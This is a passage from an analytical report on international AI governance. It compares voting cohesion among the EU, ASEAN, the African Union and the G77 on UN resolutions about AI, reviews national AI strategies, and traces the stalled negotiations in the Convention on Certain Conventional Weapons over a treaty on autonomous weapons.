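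| IETF | Participants, by rough consensus | Labels for uses of content | May affect who pays publishers | Missed its August 2025 target |
| ITU | States, usually by consensus | Support for AI standards work | No specific duty | Agreed in November 2026 |

The types of issue that von Ingersleben-Seip distinguishes seem to matter more than her types of actor. Governments agreed on interoperability in Doha, and technical experts struggled with fundamental rights in JTC 21. But the division between technical and ethical issues doesn't fit the cases very well, since the IETF's vocabulary is technical and SC 42 published a report on ethics. What someone stands to lose from a text seems to be a better guide to whether a body can agree on it.

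The closest comparison is between ISO/IEC 42001 and the European draft on quality management, which covers similar subjects and builds on the ISO/IEC text. SC 42 finished ISO/IEC 42001 as a voluntary standard that let each organisation set its own limits. JTC 21 had to rework the text when following it would count as evidence of obeying a law. Legal force was not the only thing that changed, however, because the European text also has to cover products and fundamental rights.

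A standards body's formal decision rule explains little about whether it reaches agreement. The IETF requires only rough consensus, yet its group missed its target, while the ITU reached consensus among 179 states at a three-week conference. A permissive rule doesn't help much when the objectors are companies whose cooperation the standard needs, and even a strict rule is easy to satisfy when the text requires very little of anyone.

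## How far regional blocs act as one on AI

European governments went to the ITU conference in Doha with a position they had agreed among themselves five months earlier. Such blocs can make a coalition much easier to build, because one negotiator speaks for dozens of states. But the members first have to deal with their own disagreements over remedies, and they sometimes vote together without having done so.

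The EU has 27 members, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has 11. The African Union has 55, of which 54 belong to the UN. The Group of 77 (G77), a negotiating group of developing countries, now has more than 130 members. It does much of the bargaining at the UN for African and Asian governments, though it isn't a regional bloc.

### How to measure cohesion

The simplest measure is the Rice index, named after Stuart Rice, who used it to study American legislatures in the 1920s. If Y members vote yes and N vote no,

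Rice index = |Y − N| / (Y + N)

The index is 1 if everyone votes the same way and 0 if the group splits evenly. It leaves out abstentions, which is a serious fault at the UN, because a government that dislikes a text but doesn't want to oppose its allies often abstains. The agreement index, which Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland developed for the European Parliament, treats abstention as a third choice:

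Agreement index = (M − ½(T − M)) / T

Here T is the number of members who vote or abstain, and M is the number who make the most popular choice. The index is 1 if all T members make the same choice and 0 if they split equally three ways.

Suppose that 20 of a bloc's 27 members vote yes, 2 vote no and 5 abstain. The Rice index, which ignores abstentions, is 18/22, or 0.82. The agreement index, which counts them, is (20 − 3.5)/27, or 0.61, so the bloc looks much less united.

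The gap between the two indexes can be far wider in practice. In 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a resolution about nuclear proliferation in the Middle East. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records that 12 EU members voted yes, 15 abstained and none voted no. The EU's Rice index was therefore a perfect 1, but its agreement index was 0.33.

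Small groups also score higher by chance. If every member tossed a coin to choose between yes and no, the Rice index would average about 0.25 for a group of 11 and 0.11 for a group of 54. A moderately high score is therefore weaker evidence of unity for ASEAN than for the African Union.

### How the blocs voted on military AI

At the same session, the Netherlands and South Korea proposed a resolution on AI in the military domain and its implications for peace and security. The committee adopted it by 163 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The table shows the roll-call vote by bloc.

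| Group | Yes | No | Abstained | Did not vote | Rice index | Agreement index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ASEAN | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| African Union | 44 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| All UN members | 163 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The blocs' scores are weak evidence that they act as one, because almost every state voted for the resolution. Even the UN as a whole, which does not vote as a bloc, scored 0.91 on the agreement index. The African Union's score also leaves out nine absent members. Some may have had no diplomat free that day, but if all nine stayed away to avoid taking a position, counting them as abstentions would lower the score to 0.72.

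The committee also voted separately on several paragraphs, and these votes showed disagreement that did not appear in the final vote. On one operative paragraph, Algeria, Ethiopia and Sudan abstained and 35 other African members voted yes, which gives an agreement index of 0.88. All three then voted for the resolution as a whole. The EU and ASEAN were unanimous in both votes.

A second resolution, from Mexico, split the EU. It demanded that humans keep control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI. The General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and France was the only EU member to vote against, according to the United Nations. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, published by the disarmament campaigners Reaching Critical Will, noted that some allies of nuclear-armed states had also opposed the text or abstained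 in committee.

EU governments voted together on military AI in general, but not on a specific demand about weapons that one of them owns. They also disagree about autonomous weapons. A bloc's cohesion on AI therefore seems to depend a good deal on what a text would require of the bloc's members, which an average over many votes would hide.

### How a bloc reaches a common position

Where the EU has the power to negotiate an agreement for its members, their governments give the European Commission a mandate that sets out its negotiating goals. The Commission's negotiators consult the governments during the talks. On most other UN business, diplomats from the member states meet beforehand to agree on a position, and one of them or an EU official presents it.

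The G77 is looser. A different country chairs it each year, and the chair or another member leads each negotiation and reports back. The group cannot compel members to follow the common line, so its negotiators look for wording that no member will disown.

If every member can object, the least ambitious one limits what the bloc can ask for, as in the earlier bargaining example. The members might then always vote together and score 1 on both indices, but the score would not measure what the more ambitious members gave up to reach agreement.

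Many texts also pass without a vote, so neither index can measure them. According to the United Nations, governments committed to creating an independent scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to appoint 40 experts to assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance where states could discuss policy.

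The two large blocs wanted different things from these talks. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, emphasised helping developing countries build their own expertise and giving them a real part in AI governance. Its delegate said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but warned other governments not to mistake this for a compromise on its core priorities. Denmark, speaking for the EU, said the bloc had consistently prioritised the panel's scientific independence and a dialogue open to participants other than governments.

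The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets themes for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance that cover different concerns, including human rights, open-source models and the compatibility of different approaches to governance. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, which is too little time to settle much.

### The vote on the scientific panel

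The consensus had ended by February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the 40 experts. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. A state can evidently let a text pass without a vote while strongly objecting to it, or develop strong objections within six months.

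The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 UN members did not vote.

No EU or ASEAN member voted against or abstained, so each bloc scores 1 on both indices, which ignore absences. The African Union had one abstention, from Tunisia. The G77 had Tunisia's abstention and a vote against from Paraguay, even though Uruguay, speaking for the group, had supported including developing countries in AI governance and regretted that anyone had called a vote.

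The UN's summary names only the states that voted no or abstained, but that is enough to estimate a rough minimum for agreement within the G77. About 60 UN members are outside the group. Even if all of them except the United States and Ukraine voted yes, about 59 of the 117 yes votes must have come from G77 members. That gives an agreement index of at least 0.95. The members who voted were therefore united, but as many as 72 others, more than half the group, may not have voted.

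Ukraine abstained even though its government supported the panel and joined the statement that Cyprus made for the EU and 15 other countries. It objected to one of the 40 experts, a Russian nominee who, Ukraine's delegate said, had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. Someone who saw only the vote would probably conclude that Ukraine doubted the remedy.

Researchers can supplement votes with other evidence. In the master's thesis *Group Cooperation in the UN General Assembly*, Burtscher (2025) also looks at which draft resolutions a group's members sponsor together and how often one state speaks for the rest. Joint statements show whom a government is willing to be associated with, though they can be as vague as any other agreed text.

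### What national AI strategies have in common

National AI strategies also indicate whether a bloc's members want the same things. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, coded 74 national strategies in English and three regional ones, from the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They recorded each strategy's goals, its approaches to reaching them, and its guiding principles.

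| Item | Type | National strategies that include it (of 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | Principle | 68 |
| Building national capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Human dignity | Principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Diversity and inclusion | Principle | Fewer than 35 |
| Public consultation | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
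| Legislation and regulation | Approach | Fewer than 30 |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 |
| National security | Goal | 15 |

Almost every government promises ethical AI, but most don't focus on legislation to achieve it. We can infer that at least 39 strategies make the promise without that focus. This is fairly close to agreement on the problem without agreement on the remedy, although a promise of ethical use reveals little about what a government thinks could go wrong.

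Some shared goals are no basis for a coalition. Fifty-nine national strategies aim to make their own country an AI leader, and they can't all succeed. Governments with that goal might cooperate on research but would have reason to compete for companies and skilled workers.

The scarcity of human rights and national security goals, which Faveri and Bhasin treat as divergence, is harder to interpret. If only 15 of the 74 strategies mention national security, the other 59 are alike in omitting it, and by a simple count that is more agreement than there is on human rights. A government that omits a subject also doesn't necessarily oppose it, and Faveri and Bhasin suggest that some governments may deal with AI and security in separate strategies.

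National strategies match the regional one more closely in Africa than in the other two regions. African countries' strategies share the African Union strategy's emphasis on growth, social problems, ethical use and data protection, and only two of their goals are missing from it. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little AI expertise may have used the Union's strategy as a template. That can't be the whole explanation, because any national strategy published before the Union adopted its own in 2024 must have reached the same priorities another way.

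EU member states agree with the Commission about economic ambitions, skills and regulation, but they mention human rights and national security more often than it does, and diversity and inclusion less often. The Nordic and Baltic countries share a commitment to ethics and democracy but otherwise pursue rather different goals by different means. Faveri and Bhasin conclude that the countries' regional strategy is more a declaration of values than a plan of action.

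None of this proves that governments act together. EU members' strategies follow the regional one less closely than African strategies do, yet the EU has a binding AI law and its members all voted the same way on the general resolution about military AI. African strategies follow their regional one most closely, but nine African governments were absent from that vote and one voted no. Kenya's strategy, which Faveri and Bhasin cite as an example of alignment with the African Union, aims to make Kenya the continent's leading AI hub, a position other African governments could also want for their own countries.

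### How ASEAN and the African Union differ

*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) covers 327 policy documents published from 2015 to 2024. Of these, 85 came from ASEAN, 99 from the African Union, and the rest from two wider economic forums, the G20 and Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation. The Cambridge researchers used a language model for the first round of coding and checked the quotations by hand. All four organisations concentrated on the same ten themes, including skills, gender equality and climate policy.

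ASEAN and the African Union mainly differ in how they deal with the major powers. ASEAN takes part in American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at the same time, so that none of those countries dominates. In a 2024 joint statement with the United States, it committed to preparing women, young people and rural communities to use AI. The African Union puts more effort into its own institutions. It claims sovereignty over African data to prevent what it calls digital colonialism, and wants to help design global rules instead of only receiving them.

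The blocs also use different tools for similar problems. To reduce bias, ASEAN calls for fairness safeguards when an organisation deploys an AI system, while the African Union wants the underlying data to represent African people and cultures. If a lender's software treats rural applicants unfairly, most of the burden falls on the lender under ASEAN's approach and on whoever assembled the data under the African Union's. A single standard could include both requirements, so this is one of the easier disagreements to accommodate.

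Turobov and colleagues call this *functional equivalence*, meaning that different institutions can achieve similar outcomes. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, because policy documents record what governments say they intend to do. Finding out whether the two approaches reduce bias by similar amounts would require data on actual lending or hiring decisions. A regional body's documents also leave out whatever its members could not agree to publish.

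If the documents reflect what members want, ASEAN would probably support a voluntary standard that works alongside American and Chinese rules but be reluctant to back one that forces it to choose between them. The African Union may ask for more in return for its support, such as a role in the drafting and money for training. If it gets them, it might have more reason to defend the standard.

### Whether cohesion brings influence

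A bloc can be united and still fail to get what it wants. In 2014 Eugénia da Conceição-Heldt and Sophie Meunier edited a collection of articles on whether the EU becomes more effective abroad when it speaks with a single voice, and they distinguished its internal cohesion from its external effectiveness. There are good reasons to make the same distinction for AI.

The value of a united vote depends on the decision rule. The G77 includes more than two-thirds of the UN's members, so it could pass any resolution in the General Assembly if all its members attended and voted together. The EU has only 27 of the 193 votes there, but in the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, a bloc of 13 could stop a draft on its own. Under a strict consensus rule, one state can block a text as effectively as 27 can, though unity may still help because 27 governments are harder to isolate than one.

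The G77's numbers help it most in the General Assembly, but resolutions there generally don't bind states. That mattered little for the scientific panel, whose job is to review existing research, which it can do without American approval. If the panel had needed to inspect unpublished safety tests at American AI companies, 117 votes in the Assembly would not have given it access.

A country also isn't necessarily losing the argument to its rivals when they are united. Nurullayev and Papa (2023), in *Bloc Politics at the UN*, examined 1,513 General Assembly resolutions from 1991 to 2020 on which the United States voted one way and China and Russia took a different position. Other states sided with the United States 14% of the time on average. G77 members did so 6% of the time and non-members 33%. Even the United States' NATO allies sided with it only 37% of the time, though they did so 54%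 of the time on resolutions the US State Department considered important.

These figures measure how closely states' positions matched, not whether China or Russia persuaded anyone. China may often have voted for what developing countries already wanted. The figures also leave out every resolution that passed without a vote and every vote on which the United States agreed with China or Russia.

Nurullayev and Papa also found that the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) began moving away from American positions in 2001–2005. The group did not form until 2009, so its members' positions had started to converge before they had an organisation to coordinate them. Other studies that Nurullayev and Papa review reach conflicting conclusions about whether BRICS then became more cohesive, so a bloc's meetings may do less to unite its members than the organisers think.

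The votes on AI only partly fit the old pattern. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the scientific panel, as did Russia and China. No NATO ally voted with the United States. On the general resolution about military AI, the United States and Russia voted no, while China voted yes. A government that looks for partners on AI among its usual allies could easily misjudge who agrees with it.

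A small group can have influence without many votes. Burtscher summarises Katie Laatikainen's research on SIDSDOCK, a group of small island states that established itself in the General Assembly as an advocate on climate change. Such a group may benefit from focusing on a narrow subject that its members care about more than anyone else does. For example, several small states with a shared interest in AI translation for minority languages might get further on that subject than a large bloc with positions on many subjects.

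It is hard to tell who influenced whom in any of these negotiations. After the August 2025 resolution, the EU welcomed the outcome and the G77 called it balanced. Each could point to something it had asked for, and neither had much reason to admit it would have accepted less. Comparing early drafts with the final text would help, but it wouldn't show whether other governments made a change because the bloc demanded it or because they wanted it anyway.

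Cohesion can also prevent a bloc from reaching an agreement. Suppose two governments with ideal rules at 5 and 8 form a bloc and, after difficult talks, instruct their negotiator to accept nothing below 6. If a third government will accept nothing above 5, the negotiations fail, even though both members of the bloc would have preferred a rule at 5 to no rule. If the third government could have accepted 7, the same instruction would have helped by ruling out anything weaker than 6. A strict mandate is therefore risky when the bloc doesn't know how far the other side will move.

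## Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

A united bloc can win a vote in the UN General Assembly, but any one of the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can block a text there. Nearly 100 countries wanted the convention's November 2026 review conference to lead quickly to a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). After five days and a night of talks, they accepted a mandate that doesn't contain the word "negotiate".

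### What most governments agree on

An autonomous weapon compares what its sensors detect with a stored description of a target, such as the shape and heat of a tank, and attacks if they match. Anews explains that the person who switches it on may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Many armed drones aren't autonomous, because a remote operator chooses each target. Some autonomous weapons don't use AI. A landmine, for example, arguably fits the definition because it explodes under anything heavy enough.

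Most governments accept that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Whether an attack meets these requirements depends on when and where it happens. A commander can judge this in advance for a weapon released over an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, but it is hard to see how anyone could do so for a weapon that will search a city for a week. Most governments conclude that people must keep some judgement over the use of force.

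States agree less once they try to specify how much human control autonomous weapons need. Supporters of the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" included Australia, Brazil, Germany and the UK, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Austria and Belgium would have preferred the stronger word "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase. Russia complained that people could interpret it differently, and the United States said it was a new term that humanitarian law did not require. Accepting the phrase might have meant accepting a new legal duty, so the dispute over wording was partly about the remedy.

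### Four remedies

The most ambitious remedy is a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Anews reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes humanitarian law, wants to ban those that are unpredictable or that target people directly. Restrictions on the others might limit the area they can search or how long they can operate. Supporters argue that specific rules would give everyone the same test, instead of leaving each army to judge its own weapons under general principles.

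A political declaration would set out similar principles without creating legal duties. Governments can agree on one quickly, without parliamentary ratification, and revise it as the technology changes. But they can also ignore it with few consequences.

The United States largely favours letting each state set its own controls in line with existing humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. On this view, governments mainly need guidance on how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons. American officials have also argued that autonomy could protect civilians by making some attacks more precise.

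Russia comes closest to wanting no new rule at all, probably in part because it wants more freedom to develop such weapons.

These remedies overlap more than they appear to in the governments' arguments. Most of a treaty's articles could explain how existing law applies, and in November negotiators tried to write a mandate for something like that.

### Three years of drafting without deciding

The convention is a framework with five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, such as incendiary weapons or blinding lasers, and states choose which protocols to join. Russia could have let the others write a binding protocol on autonomous weapons and then refused to join it. Its veto therefore protected it less from new legal duties than from other effects a protocol might have, such as diplomatic pressure and a shared view of which weapons are unacceptable.

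The parties hold a review conference every five years and a shorter meeting most years. A group of governmental experts, open to all parties, does the detailed work. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the group's chair describes this wording as a carefully crafted formula. It meant that governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one could work on the same draft for three years.

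According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states that wanted to start negotiations on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week of March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined. By August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the convention among the supporters, just over half the membership.

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, its chair later told a preparatory committee, according to a UN transcript. In closing statements that week or a few days earlier, Turkey's delegate called the elements a solid basis for further work, according to another UN transcript. But the group reached consensus only after American and Russian delegates had spent about 15 hours editing the text and had removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike, according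 to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*. The consensus rule thus weakened the elements, and two months later it was used to weaken the mandate as well.

### What happened in November

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the expert group negotiate a treaty in 2027, with 25 days of talks and a draft protocol by the end of them (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Their proposal did not list any prohibitions, so governments could support it without agreeing on what to ban. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that supports a treaty, and his articles give the most detailed public account of the negotiations.

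Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's committees, then suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). It allowed five more days of negotiations than the seven countries' plan and an extra year to finish. The United States proposed a five-year timetable, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

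On the first day, Russia objected to the participation of observers, including the EU and civil society organisations, so the parties had to continue in informal meetings. There had also been a dispute over procedure around the parties' annual meeting in November 2025, which skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. In 2026 the informal meetings kept many campaigners out of the room, and the parties never carried out the review of the convention that was the formal purpose of their meeting.

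The draft mandate became steadily weaker behind closed doors. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the sequence as follows.

| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "negotiate" and "protocol" in brackets beside weaker alternatives |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
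| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

By 2:00 the draft no longer promised a treaty, yet Russia still reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorised him to accept negotiations of any kind. Whether this was true or a bargaining tactic, the other delegations could get a text only by making further concessions.

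They probably kept conceding because they had more to lose. The expert group's mandate expired at the end of 2026, and without a new one the convention would have had no process on autonomous weapons. That would have suited Russia reasonably well. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law called the result disappointing but much better than it could have been, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). In the bargaining model, this happens when the actor that wants the weakest rule also has the least to lose if talks fail.

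Press accounts differ on who blocked a binding mandate. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents. Løvold blames Russia and the United States. RBC-Ukraine, retelling a Guardian report, says diplomats accused the Russian delegation of stalling in bad faith but thought the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept.

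These accounts are compatible. The United States opposed a binding mandate throughout, but it did not need to use its own veto while Russia was objecting. Under a consensus rule, the second most reluctant state can let the most reluctant one take the blame. So nobody can tell from the last night of talks whether the United States would have accepted the 2:00 draft if Russia had.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told reporters that the parties would decide at the end of the two-year mandate whether the text should be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the work would require intensive negotiations even though the mandate did not use the word. She may be right, since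 diplomats can negotiate whatever the process is called. But the decision on legal status also needs consensus, so Russia and the United States could each block it in 2028.

### Majority votes in New York

The General Assembly has addressed autonomous weapons by majority vote. Its First Committee approved a resolution on them in each of the three calendar years before the Geneva conference.

| Year | Yes | No | Abstained | Who voted no |
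|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for another resolution. In 2023 the Assembly had asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in 2024 it arranged consultations in New York. The ICRC describes the 2026 text as a call to negotiate an instrument. Support has held up fairly well as the resolutions have become more demanding. But the United States voted yes in 2023 and 2024 and no in 2025, and that reversal matters more than a change of seven or eight votes among states that don't build these weapons.

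The 163 governments that voted yes are not necessarily all ready to accept a treaty. About 67 UN members are outside the weapons convention. Even if all of them voted yes in October, roughly 96 of the yes votes must have come from the convention's parties, or about three-quarters of its membership. Stop Killer Robots counted a similar number, over 95, as supporting a treaty in Geneva. So there was a majority in both places, and the decision rule explains much of the difference in outcome.

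The consensus rule doesn't fully explain the failure to agree on a treaty mandate in Geneva, because a government can support a non-binding resolution without changing its military plans. Some governments might have hesitated over a mandate even under majority voting.

### Voluntary declarations

Governments that can't agree on a treaty might still agree on voluntary principles. The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to review the legality of new systems, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not.

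A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in the same month. These summits cover all military uses of AI, including logistics and intelligence analysis, so governments don't have to settle which weapons to ban.

| Summit | Text | States that endorsed it | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60, including the US and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite, and Israel |
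| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | 61, including the US | China |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Commitment to a set of principles | 35 of the 85 countries present | US and China |

No government could veto these texts, but any that disliked one could decline to endorse it, which reduced participation. The drop from 61 to 35 endorsements shows that voluntary principles don't necessarily attract the states that reject a treaty. The United States declined to endorse a non-binding text in A Coruña, so its objection wasn't only to being legally bound. However, its relations with European allies were strained in February 2026, and some governments may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to the text.

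There is still some support among the major powers for human control over autonomous weapons. During the Geneva conference, American diplomats said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for it that week, though the United States still held back from a treaty.

A government can support both a voluntary declaration and a treaty. Belgium endorsed the American declaration and was also one of the seven countries behind the treaty proposal. The declaration competes with a treaty only if a government uses it to argue that no treaty is needed.

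### Europe's split and other regions' unity

EU states have disagreed about autonomous weapons for years. Austria and Ireland have pressed for a treaty, while larger military powers have been more cautious. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a joint working paper from France, Germany, Italy and four smaller countries, and a separate one from Austria.

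By November 2025 these governments had moved closer together. All of them signed a joint paper backing a move to negotiations, which the UN (2025) published on behalf of 44 states. But only 15 of the EU's 27 members signed it. Counting signatures as yes votes and missing signatures as no votes would give the EU a Rice index of 3/27, or 0.11, but would exaggerate the split, because the members that didn't sign did not necessarily object. The Dutch ambassador was chairing the expert group and may have wanted to appear neutral. Malta didn't sign either, but it had co-sponsored the UN General Assembly's draft resolution that autumn, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

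Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, also did not sign. They may be reluctant to restrict a weapon that could help them against a larger army. This can't be the only consideration, since Finland signed and has a much longer border with Russia.

At the same meeting, all 27 members signed a second paper defending the rights of observers (UN, 2025). The EU is an observer at the convention, so its members could unite behind its right to speak in Geneva without agreeing on what it should say.

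Reports from the 2026 conference conflict on the positions of France and Germany. RBC-Ukraine lists both, along with the UK, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, as opposing a new binding law and preferring a non-binding agreement. Yet according to Bot Mutiny, both were among 50 states that had called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate. The governments' own signatures are better evidence than a list in a news report. Head Topics reports that France sought support during the conference for a mix of binding and non-binding provisions, and journalists may have mistaken that compromise for opposition.

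Other regions have been more united. Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a binding instrument at a conference in Costa Rica in February 2023. The Caribbean Community adopted its own declaration that September, and West African governments made a similar call in Freetown in April 2024. Nine of the 14 sponsors of a complete draft treaty were Latin American, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. A 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General includes a joint reply from 22 states, nearly all of them in Latin America, including Cuba, Venezuela and Argentina (UN).

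Most of these countries don't build advanced autonomous weapons, so they would give up little under a treaty. They also have a direct reason to want one. The UN human rights office has warned that such weapons could spread to armed groups and criminal organisations, which already control territory in parts of both regions. Their support makes a veto more embarrassing, but that evidently didn't deter Russia.

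### Leaving the convention

Løvold concluded after the conference that states wanting a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Governments have done this twice with other weapons. In 1996 the convention's parties tightened its rules on mines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban outside the convention, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa in December 1997.

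Talks on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, followed the same course. In the UN document *Proposal for a mandate to negotiate a legally-binding instrument* (2006), Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden asked the convention's review conference for such a mandate, but did not get it. Norway opened separate talks in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a treaty 15 months later. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand were also among the seven sponsors of the 2026 proposal, so their diplomats are familiar with this route.

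The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither treaty. The states that did join have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines and, by the end of 2023, all the cluster munitions they had declared. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared. Recorded casualties from mines and similar devices fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013. The end of several wars and better-funded clearance also contributed to that fall, and casualties later rose again.

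The treaties' influence on outsiders is harder to establish. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, before the ban existed, and used almost none for decades after the 1991 Gulf War. But it sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Russia has used both weapons there. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the mine ban, citing the threat from Russia. A treaty without the major powers can therefore change its members' behaviour for many years, but members may leave once they expect to fight a power that never joined.

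Autonomous weapons would probably put more strain on such a treaty. Many armies had come to doubt that anti-personnel mines were worth the harm they caused, but they expect autonomy to become more useful. For example, an autonomous drone, unlike a remotely piloted one, can keep attacking after an enemy has jammed its radio link. A government that gave up this ability while its rivals kept it would be at a disadvantage, like the firm that runs a costly safety test alone.

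Compliance would also be harder to check. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse and watch soldiers destroy them. But two drones may differ only in a software setting that requires a person to approve each strike, and their owner could change it in minutes. Campaigners against mines also had tens of thousands of victims to point to, while investigators often can't establish whether a person or a machine chose a particular drone's target.

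A treaty along the lines the ICRC suggests might face less difficulty. It would leave many autonomous weapons legal, including most systems that shoot down incoming missiles, so members would give up less than they did with mines. It could also affect countries that stay outside. American forces often fight alongside European ones, and a European government bound by the treaty might refuse to join operations that used banned weapons. This pressure would be weaker on Russia, which objected most in Geneva, because it has few allies likely to join the treaty.

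Treaty supporters could use the General Assembly instead of an independent conference, an option that Stop Killer Robots raised before the review conference. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international weapons sales, and the General Assembly adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. Opponents can refuse to join a treaty adopted this way, but they can't stop others from writing it, and it has the authority of a UN vote.

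It is less clear how many governments would follow. A separate Brazilian paper published by the UN (2025) shows that the 44 states that signed the 2025 joint paper supported negotiations *within* the weapons convention. France and Germany may value the convention because Russia, China and the United States belong to it, and may see much less point in a treaty without them. But France, Germany and the UK eventually joined the bans on mines and cluster munitions.

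The expert group's two-year mandate makes it harder to find out which governments would side with the treaty's supporters over the major military powers. In 1996 and 2006, supporters of a ban could say that the convention's members had refused to act. Until the group reports in 2028, a government that doesn't want to choose a side can say that the talks in Geneva haven't failed yet.

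## Ways to agree without choosing one remedy

The expert group in Geneva has until 2028 to recommend what kind of instrument it is writing. Governments left a similar dispute open when they signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. Two and a half years later, they agreed on numerical limits in the Montreal Protocol.

Two groups of countries disagreed about how to control chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams that release chlorine high in the atmosphere. The Toronto Group, made up of Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States, wanted to ban most uses of CFCs in aerosols. The European Community, the EU's forerunner, wanted to cap CFC production capacity.

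Each side proposed roughly what it had already done at home. Several members of the Toronto Group had restricted aerosols by the early 1980s, and the European Community had frozen its production capacity in 1980. European factories were running well below capacity, so they could have kept increasing production under the cap. An aerosol ban would have cost American companies very little and left them free to sell more CFCs for other uses.

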